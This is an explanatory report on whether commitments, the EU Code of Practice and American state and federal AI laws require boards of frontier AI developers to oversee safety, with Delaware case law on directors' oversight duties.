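# Do laws and codes require board-level oversight of AI safety at frontier developers?

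## What would it mean for a law to require board-level oversight of AI safety?

Board-level oversight of AI safety means that a company's directors supervise how it manages the risk of severe harm from its AI models, such as help with building a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024, governments have drawn up commitments, codes and statutes on how these companies should manage such risks, and several cover who inside the company is in charge. Whether they require anything of the board depends on what counts as a requirement.

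### Who does what in a company

A company's board of directors supervises the executives who run it. The board sets the company's broad aims, decides how much risk it may take, and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. The executives make the daily decisions, including when to train a model and when to release it. An executive can also sit on the board, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does, but many directors of a large company have no other job there. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that these non-executive directors work part-time and rely on information from the executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

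Boards give some of their work to committees of a few directors, who study one subject, such as the accounts or the company's risks, and report back to the rest of the board. A chief risk officer is the most senior manager responsible for risk. Internal audit is a unit inside the company that checks whether risk controls work and reports its findings to the board, usually through an audit committee. The term does not cover engineers who test their own company's model before release, although they are also doing an audit internally. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that account.

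The standard description of these roles is the "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. People in the first line run the activity that creates the risk and remain responsible for managing it. People in the second line monitor the risk, provide expertise and challenge the first line. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both and gives the board assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements about whether the controls are adequate. At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that train and release models, and the second would include the people who test those models for dangerous capabilities and challenge release plans. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), an earlier article by Schuett, applied the model to AI companies, partly because it could help boards oversee management. The IIA's *Statements of Position*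 have included a revised version of the model since July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the core structure. The IIA also acknowledges that not every organization has to have internal audit.

A safety team normally sits in the second line, which limits its independence. The IIA's earlier position paper allowed for a chief risk officer with a direct line to the board, and noted that some regulators require this. It added that second-line staff who take part in management's decisions are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to.

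### Reports, oversight and reporting lines

A board oversees a risk when its directors act on the information they receive about it, for example by setting a limit, questioning executives, asking for proof that a control works, or ordering a change and later checking whether it happened. A board can receive reports on a risk for years without overseeing it in this sense.

Neither makes the board the safety team's boss. A manager reports to whoever can appoint, pay and dismiss them. The IIA's account of internal audit illustrates a full reporting line to the board. The directors hire and fire the head of audit, approve the audit plan and budget, and meet the head of audit without executives present. A head of safety who briefs the directors every quarter, but whose job and salary depend on the chief executive, has access to the board but still reports to the chief executive.

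### Four kinds of duty, and a test case

A legislature can involve the board in quite different ways. The sample clauses below are invented. American state laws use the term "catastrophic risk" for the severe harms they cover. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is defined differently.

| Duty | Sample clause | What a company must do to comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure duty | "A developer shall publish a description of how it governs catastrophic risk." | Describe its existing arrangement truthfully, whatever that is |
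| Information duty | "Each quarter the chief executive shall give the board a written assessment of catastrophic risk." | Deliver the document |
| Designation duty | "A developer shall name a senior officer who is responsible for compliance with this Act." | Pick a person, who may be the chief executive |
| Structural duty | "The board shall maintain a risk committee, which alone may appoint or dismiss the head of safety." | Create the committee and move the power to it |

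Only the structural clause changes who holds power over the safety team. The information clause gives directors information they need for oversight, but a board that files the assessment unread still complies. Lawmakers can also make the board responsible for oversight without specifying how it must carry it out. Real texts mix these types of duty. The EU's Code of Practice, for instance, divides responsibility for risk among several levels of the company.

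The duties are easier to tell apart when applied to an imaginary company whose head of safety reports to the chief executive, whose board hears about safety once a year, and which has no risk committee or internal audit. Such a company is plausible. Schuett found no sign in what developers had made public up to 2024 that they had set up board risk committees or internal audit, though he allowed that they might have them under other names or without having disclosed them.

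The test company can satisfy the disclosure clause immediately by publishing the facts just given, and the designation clause by naming its head of safety. It fails the information clause because its briefing is yearly and the clause requires a quarterly one, but it could comply by producing three more documents a year. It would have to reorganize to satisfy the structural clause.

### What Delaware law already requires

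Directors have duties under ordinary company law even without an AI statute. In the United States, those duties come mainly from the state where the company is incorporated, often Delaware for large companies. The relevant Delaware doctrine is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that had contracts with doctors who also sent it patients. Federal law prohibited paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. In August 1994, three years into a federal investigation, a grand jury indicted the company for breaking that law, and shareholders promptly sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all.

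A 1963 Delaware decision had said that directors need not set up a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing unless they have cause for suspicion. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, read that decision narrowly. He reasoned that directors cannot supervise a company they know nothing about, so they must try in good faith to make sure that a system exists to bring them timely and accurate information, including information about compliance with the law. He left the system's level of detail to their business judgment. He also thought the Caremark directors had very probably done nothing wrong. The ruling approved a settlement under which they paid nothing and the company promised, among other things, a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year. Allen was not much impressed by the committee, since the board already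 had one that did similar work. The shareholders had bargained for something like a structural duty, but the legal duty Allen announced prescribed no structure.

The leading case on board oversight of safety is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion on Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products carried listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in early 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to the shareholder who sued, inspectors had been finding faults at the plants since 2009, and the company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the problems, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings do not mention listeria, only a remark in September that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. On February 13, 2015,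 Texas health officials notified the company that they had also found listeria in its products, but the board did not discuss this at its meeting six days later.

The shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring management to bring it safety reports, and no regular time to discuss the subject. The directors answered that the company followed federal food rules, had safety manuals, hired auditors and briefed the board on operations. A lower court agreed and dismissed the claim, reasoning that a monitoring system existed and the shareholder was really complaining that it had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine wrote that the manuals and inspections showed that management was following the rules, but not that the board had its own system for learning about food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The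 same reasoning would count against an AI developer that cited its published safety framework and testing team to show how its directors kept themselves informed.

The court held that the allegations, if true, supported an inference of bad faith, so the case could go forward. It did not find the directors liable or say that boards must have a safety committee. Strine noted that shareholders usually lose these suits because the board had a relevant committee, a regular reporting protocol or outside monitors. Any of these can be evidence of a genuine effort.

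### How far the duty reaches

A shareholder who brings such a claim has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring what came through it. Even gross carelessness is not enough. Allen called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in company law for a plaintiff to win on. In July 2025, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial. Yehonatan Shiman, writing in September 2026 on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, describes this as perhaps the first time in Delaware's history that a public company's director stood trial under Caremark.

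The lawsuits against Boeing's directors show what the duty of oversight can achieve and what its limits are. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) recounts that shareholders sued the directors over safety oversight after two 737 MAX crashes killed hundreds of people. The court let the suit proceed, and it ended in 2021 in one of the largest settlements of its kind. In 2024 a panel blew off another Boeing jet in flight, federal auditors alleged 97 breaches of the rules, and shareholders sued again. The court dismissed that case in August 2026, as Yim, Cohen and colleagues report in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. This time the board had a committee of independent directors with engineering and safety expertise, and it discussed safety at every meeting. Its efforts had brought little improvement, but that did not change the outcome. Yim and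 colleagues contrast the ruling with a 2025 decision against the directors of Regions Bank, where the court took a broader view, so the limits of the duty are not settled. But directors who set up an oversight system and pay attention to it are fairly safe from liability, even if the product is unsafe.

*The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post on AI systems that modify themselves, argues that directors are much more exposed to liability when a danger involves breaking a law than when it is only a business risk. It draws this lesson from the Delaware courts' dismissal of a claim against the board of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to get into thousands of organizations. The post considers the safety of self-modifying AI systems a plausible candidate for "mission critical" treatment, though "no court has yet so held." A statute that imposes safety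 obligations on developers, as California's SB 53 does, therefore strengthens the Delaware duty even if it never mentions directors, because a board that ignores safety is then also ignoring legal compliance.

Directors owe this duty to the company, not to the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. At Blue Bell, the relevant loss was the money the outbreak cost the business, and the families of the people who died had no claim under this doctrine. If a disaster harmed millions of people outside the developer, their injuries would matter in such a suit only to the extent that they cost the developer money.

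Several leading developers come under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware's statute gives outsiders no right to sue over how directors strike this balance. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, and took the Delaware form when it restructured in 2025. Google's parent, Alphabet, has been a Delaware company since its creation in 2015, and the suit against Meta's directors was a Delaware case. Chinese developers were never under Delaware law, and companies that are can leave, as SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, did when it moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

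### The test company under Delaware law

The test company would probably pass. Neither Caremark nor Marchand requires it to have a risk committee or internal audit, or to move its head of safety out from under the chief executive. Its weak point is the yearly briefing, and whether that is enough depends largely on who controls it. If the directors have asked for a set report on the company's gravest risks and they discuss it, a shareholder would have to argue that they knew they were failing in their duty because a yearly report was so obviously inadequate. That would be hard, although models can change a great deal in a year, and Strine's own examples of a regular schedule were quarterly and twice-yearly. If the chief executive instead chooses what to say about safety each January, the company looks more like Blue Bell, where the board heard whatever management chose to pass on.

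The doctrine also gives boards one reason to keep safety reporting thin. To show that directors ignored a warning, a shareholder must show that they saw it, and a board that hears about safety once a year sees few warnings. In the second Boeing case, the plaintiffs drew 95 pages of allegations largely from reports the board had received, and the judge was wary of treating thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Under Marchand, a board that arranges to hear nothing at all risks liability, but one briefing a year may be enough to avoid that while leaving little record. Because shareholders bring these suits to recover losses, a court is unlikely to review a board's oversight until something has gone badly wrong.

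In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers must oversee their own areas and report serious warnings to the board. A head of safety who is an officer also has this duty, and should report a dangerous test result in March rather than wait for the January briefing. But in the test company, the head of safety ordinarily reaches the directors through the chief executive, who may want to release the model and can dismiss the head of safety.

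## What do the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice ask of boards?

The first international commitments on frontier AI safety, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, place no requirements on boards. The European Union's Code of Practice, which followed in July 2025, describes a board committee for risk, a risk officer and an internal audit unit. But a company may use another body in place of the board committee, and no clause puts the safety team under the directors.

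### The Seoul commitments

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight commitments. In the first five, companies promise to assess their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, and hold back a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Only commitment VI concerns how a company organizes itself. In it, companies promise to set up "internal accountability and governance frameworks" for carrying out the first five, to keep these under constant review, and to decide who does the work and give them sufficient resources.

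Commitment VI does not mention a board, a committee or a reporting line, and each company judges for itself what resources are sufficient. It resembles a designation duty, except that the person need not be senior. The test company from the previous section could satisfy it by writing down that its head of safety manages severe risks, giving that person a reasonable budget and keeping the document under review. Under commitment VII, the companies also promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the other commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

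The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as China's Zhipu.ai and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presents the agreement as committing them to "accountable governance structures", which is firmer wording than that of commitment VI. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalties and nobody assigned to check compliance. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. In the same announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who later helped write the EU Code of Practice, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

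### What the AI Act says about governance

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

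Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarizes the four duties Article 55 gives these companies. They must test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would; assess and reduce systemic risks; monitor, report and address serious incidents; and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention directors or internal governance. Recital 114, in the law's explanatory preamble, gives accountability and governance processes as an example of the risk-management policies a company might adopt. It does not mention boards either, and recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties.

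Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has ten commitments. Under Commitment 8, companies that sign the Code agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organization, give those people appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture.

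The chapter uses the EU term "management body" because company law differs between countries. In Germany, one board runs a company and another supervises it, while an American company has a single board. At an American developer, "the management body in its supervisory function" therefore means the board of directors. It is less clear who makes up the management body in its executive function. The glossary describes the management body as an organ that companies appoint under national law. An American vice president doesn't fit that description, but Measure 8.1 gives a vice president as an example of a member, so the drafters evidently meant to include senior executives.

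### Measure 8.1, step by step

Measure 8.1 begins by listing four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping with this work and checking it. Assurance means giving the board, or another suitable independent body, evidence that the processes are adequate. The last three correspond to the three lines model.

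The company then divides these responsibilities among five levels, in whatever way suits its structure and complexity:

- the board "or another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)"
- the executives
- the operational teams
- internal assurance providers, such as internal audit, "if available"
- external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, "if available"

Finally, Measure 8.1 sets four conditions. A company that meets them all, as appropriate to the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. It may organize itself differently, but then it must be able to convince the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, that its arrangement is good enough.

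| Responsibility | Who holds it under the presumption | Relief for smaller companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One director may hold the main responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, with managers below them responsible for parts of it | None |
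| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product development or similar work | At least one executive has the task; the text does not repeat the ban on running research or product |
| Assurance | A party such as the head of internal audit, with the support of an internal audit unit or equivalent, and of outside assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the processes itself |

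The relief applies to small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, and to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far too big to qualify.

### How much of this reaches the board

A company can meet the oversight condition by giving the responsibility to an independent body, without involving its directors. The glossary defines "independent external" people as those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but it does not define an independent body. Measure 8.1 does not specify who appoints the body's members, whether they may see test results, or whether they can delay a release, so a council of outside advisers might qualify.

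The condition also refers to a committee of the board, not the full board, although the list of five levels includes the full board. On a strict reading, a company whose full board discusses systemic risk every month could comply with the measure but could not rely on the presumption.

The risk officer is an executive who may not also run research or product development. A chief executive who is responsible for both presumably cannot take the role, but can still appoint, pay and dismiss the person who does. The Code therefore allows the people who monitor risk and the people who build models to report to the same chief executive. Measure 8.1 gives the officer no right to meet the directors alone and no protection from dismissal.

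Only assurance has to go to the board or its substitute, and it concerns whether the company's processes are adequate, not whether a particular model is safe to release. Measure 8.1 does not specify how often the assurance must be given. It also does not require the directors to hire and fire the head of audit, as the full reporting line described earlier would. The Code therefore does not require the safety team to report to the board, or even to brief it.

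The relief for small companies involves directors more directly than the rules for large ones. A small company's board must periodically assess the risk processes, for instance by approving the yearly review of the company's safety framework, and the text offers no independent body as an alternative. At a large company, a council and an auditor could do everything the presumption requires above the executive level.

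The chapter is more exact about what companies must tell the regulator than about what they must tell the board. A company must notify the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within ten days if someone has died. Commitment 9, which contains these deadlines, sets none for telling the directors. The company's safety framework must describe how the company has allocated responsibility for systemic risk, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company's own procedures determine whether the board or someone else must approve the framework.

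### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 comes closer to giving the board a task of its own. Companies must ensure that their "management bodies" oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. A company cannot assign this oversight to an independent body instead. But unlike Measure 8.1, Measure 8.2 does not specify the supervisory function, so a company could argue that its executives' control of the budget is enough. That argument is not strong, because the glossary treats supervision as part of a management body's role.

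Under Measure 8.3, companies promote a healthy risk culture. Indicators include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, staff being able to challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys finding that people are comfortable raising concerns. Another is that staff who assess and reduce systemic risk have suitable incentives and "sufficient independence". A company could cite a reporting line to the board as evidence of independence, but it could also cite bonuses that do not depend on release dates.

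The final text is weaker than an earlier draft on whistleblowers. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, had sixteen safety and security commitments. Commitment II.10 contained the same three promises as the final Commitment 8 in almost the same words. It also said that responsibilities and resources should be proportionate to the company's structure and the risks of its models, which the final version moved into the measures. The draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about systemic risks. In the final Code, non-retaliation is instead one of the example indicators of a healthy culture under Measure 8.3. The final wording covers more people and more kinds of retaliation, and EU whistleblower law applies regardless, but an example of an indicator is a weaker promise than a commitment.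 This change also disadvantages directors, because a board that depends on executives for information may learn of a problem only after an employee has gone outside the company.

### The test company under the Code

Measure 8.1 is worded generally enough that the test company could name the whole board as overseer, the head of research as owner of the risks and the head of safety as their monitor. The company lacks assurance, because it has no internal audit and nobody else outside the safety work tells the directors whether the controls are adequate. It might ask its legal department to check the controls each year and report to the board. The AI Office could reasonably object that a yearly check by lawyers does not suit a company that trains some of the world's most capable models.

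To rely on the presumption, the company would have to set up a board committee or an independent body, and an internal audit unit or an equivalent. It might also have to promote the head of safety to the executive team. Measure 8.1 therefore in effect requires a large company that wants the presumption to change its structure. But the head of safety would still report to the chief executive, and if the company chose an independent body for both oversight and assurance, the company's directors could still hear about safety only once a year.

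### What signing changes

No company has to sign the Code. A company that does may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. *Article 55* requires companies that follow neither the Code nor a standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance".

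A company that meets the four conditions in Measure 8.1 is presumed to have fulfilled that measure, but this does not create a presumption that it has complied with the Act. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. Complying with a formal EU standard, by contrast, would create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

Signing the Code has advantages. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so in practice they will be held to Commitment 8 even though Article 55 does not mention governance. Companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models, according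 to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Bertuzzi (2025) added in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines.

The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. TechInformed found no Chinese company among the first signatories, and Zhipu.ai, which had signed in Seoul, is not on the Commission's list.

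Meta must still obey the Act (Euronews, 2025). It has to show that it assesses and reduces systemic risk adequately, but it can argue that it does so without a risk committee, because Article 55 does not require one. A signatory can also defend not having a committee, but it has to account for all four responsibilities in Measure 8.1.

Whether or not a company signs, the Act probably strengthens its directors' duty under Caremark, as other safety statutes do.

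### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate companies, order changes or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for false or incomplete answers to a request for information. Before ordering a company to act, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission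 can then make binding. If a company offered to set up a board risk committee, the Commission could in principle make that commitment binding.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described one set of questions on safety and security and another on copyright and transparency. Questions about who oversees risk would fall under safety and security, but he did not mention any. In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after attacks by AI systems, according to *KI-Angriffe*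 (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Office has yet pressed any company on Commitment 8.

The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs to encourage consistent use of the Code, could settle open questions such as what counts as a suitable independent body. The companies would then have a say in how strict the answer is.

The AI Office will also need staff to check compliance. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. A few officials can confirm from a company's framework that a risk committee exists, but to find out whether it has ever questioned a release, they would need its records and probably interviews. It should help that signatories must keep track of key risk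 management decisions and show them to the office on request. Employees may also help, since Mätzler reports that the office has opened a whistleblower channel.

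## What do American laws and bills require of directors and officers?

No American statute on frontier AI requires a board to oversee safety, form a committee or take charge of the safety team. California and Illinois come closest by requiring large developers to show their directors, at least once a quarter, any warnings that safety staff have submitted through an anonymous channel. Requirements for officers have shrunk since SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have made companies name senior staff responsible for compliance and have a top executive sign a yearly statement.

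The table compares SB 1047 with the three state laws that followed and with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

| Text | Status | Publish how the company governs risk | Name senior staff responsible for compliance | Outside audit of those people's authority | Show staff warnings to directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, in a safety protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
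| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, from 2028 | Not directly | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | Yes | Not directly | Yes | No |

### SB 1047: named staff, an audit and a signature

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. It required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, and to designate "senior personnel" responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors complied with it. The bill did not define "senior" or specify whom these people would report to.

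From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the company's compliance every year. The audit report would have had to assess internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior personnel, and the company would have had to publish a redacted copy. The word "empowerment" could have mattered a good deal. An auditor can confirm a designation by reading a memo, but judging whether the head of safety has real authority would require asking about budget, access to test results, power to delay a release, and perhaps who can dismiss that person.

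The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that. The board had no part in it. The statement had to include an assessment of what severe harm the model might cause and how likely the protocol was to fall short, and a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed. Signing it would have made it hard for a top executive to claim ignorance. But a chief technology officer often helps run the teams that build the models, so the officer could have been vouching for controls on their own work.

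The bill involved directors through its whistleblower rules. Developers had to provide an anonymous internal channel through which employees, contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks could report that the company had broken the law, misled people about its protocol or failed to tell employees about known risks. At least once a quarter, the company had to share each report and its response with the officers and directors not implicated in it.

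In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, not to these governance clauses. The next bill still omitted most of the clauses.

### What SB 53 kept

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 does not require developers to designate senior personnel, undergo an audit or sign a statement of compliance.

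A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten items. The only one that remains on governance is how the developer approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure it carries out the rest. Either a board risk committee or a weekly meeting of managers would fit that description.

SB 53 kept the anonymous channel and the quarterly sharing with officers and directors, but fewer people can use the channel. It is open to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, who can use it to report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the Act. Contractors have no right to use it, and engineers who train models may not have one either, although other California whistleblower law still protects those engineers.

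If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. This exception has two weaknesses. It does not forbid sharing, so an accused chief executive may still see the report. And if an employee accuses the whole board of ignoring a danger, the company does not have to show the report to any director.

### How a promise about the board becomes enforceable

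SB 53 can indirectly require a company to involve its board, because a large developer must follow its own framework as well as publish it. If the framework says that a board committee reviews the results of biological weapons tests before each release, the company breaks the law by releasing a model without that review, even though no law otherwise requires it. California's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A materially false statement about following the framework is a separate violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

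The company decides what to promise, though, and can withdraw a promise later. It must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but the Act sets no standard for the justification. The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague about their boards, because a company that commits its board to specific tasks takes on more legal risk than one that writes that directors "may receive updates". The $1 million penalty is small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a committee met, so the attorney general would probably depend on an employee to report a missed review.

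### Who enforces the sharing rule

The attorney general's $1 million penalty does not cover a failure to share staff reports with directors. It applies to listed violations, such as failing to publish a required document or breaking the company's own framework. The sharing rule is in a separate part of the Act, within California's Labor Code. SB 1047 had put the equivalent rule in a chapter that the attorney general could enforce directly, including by seeking a court order.

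SB 53 leaves enforcement mainly to employees. An employee can ask for an injunction, and a court can award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins a case under the whistleblower section. These provisions fit an employee who has suffered retaliation much better than one whose report never reached the board. The second employee might not even find out, since the company's required monthly update covers its investigation and response, not who has read the report. The Act also mentions administrative proceedings, which suggests a role for the state's Labor Commissioner, and the attorney general might be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices. Neither route is as clear as a specific penalty for keeping reports from the board would be.

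The rule could have an effect even without a penalty, because a director who ignores a warning is more exposed to liability under Delaware's duty of oversight.

### What the test company would have to change in California

Under SB 1047, the test company from the first section could have named its head of safety, who reports to the chief executive, as the responsible senior person and had the chief executive sign the yearly statement. A conscientious auditor would have noted that the chief executive could dismiss the person in charge of compliance, and the public might have read about it, but the bill did not require the company to change the arrangement.

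Under SB 53, the company can describe the arrangement in its framework and leave it unchanged. It has to set up the anonymous channel and pass any reports to the directors every quarter. This is a real change, because a safety researcher could now reach the directors without going through the chief executive. But the rule covers only what employees choose to report. In a quarter with no reports, the company doesn't have to send the directors anything, and even a full set of complaints wouldn't replace a regular account of the company's risks. The directors also don't have to discuss or answer the reports they receive.

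### New York and Illinois

New York's law lost its governance provisions in two stages. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provided for audit reports and had a section on employees' rights. The text that passed in June 2025 had no section on employees, and its rule on redactions no longer mentioned audit reports, which suggests that the legislature had dropped the audit by then. The requirement to "designate senior personnel" responsible for compliance was removed later.

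Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's amending bill repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modeled on SB 53, which does not require companies to designate personnel. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. New York did not adopt California's whistleblower rules, so its law does not require companies to tell directors anything.

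Illinois, by contrast, became the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* revives part of SB 1047's audit requirement almost word for word. From 2028, auditors must assess a large developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment" of senior personnel.

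The Illinois legislature copied the audit of these people but not the duty to appoint them. If an auditor finds that a company has put nobody senior in charge, the report should note this as a weakness, but the company has not clearly broken any rule. Even so, the audit is the closest any American statute comes to examining reporting lines. The test company would have to pay an independent expert to assess how much power its head of safety has, then publish the assessment, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

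Illinois also requires companies to share anonymous staff reports with officers and directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as going beyond California's law, but SB 53 has the same rule in nearly the same words. If anything, the Illinois rule is harder to enforce. A company that kept these reports from its directors would face no obvious consequence under the Act, because breaking this rule carries no penalty, the Act creates no private right to sue, and the yearly audit covers a different section. Breaking the framework, by contrast, can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

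Bills in other states follow a similar pattern. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts are part of it. Massachusetts lawmakers have also considered an amendment on naming a responsible officer, which would be a designation duty.

### The FRONTIER Act

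The main federal proposal would give outsiders a larger role in judging governance without giving directors any duties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their "internal governance practices." It would also require a yearly audit that includes the same assessment of senior personnel as in Illinois.

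The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the company's "governance policies and practices", along with its framework, monitoring and safeguards, keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

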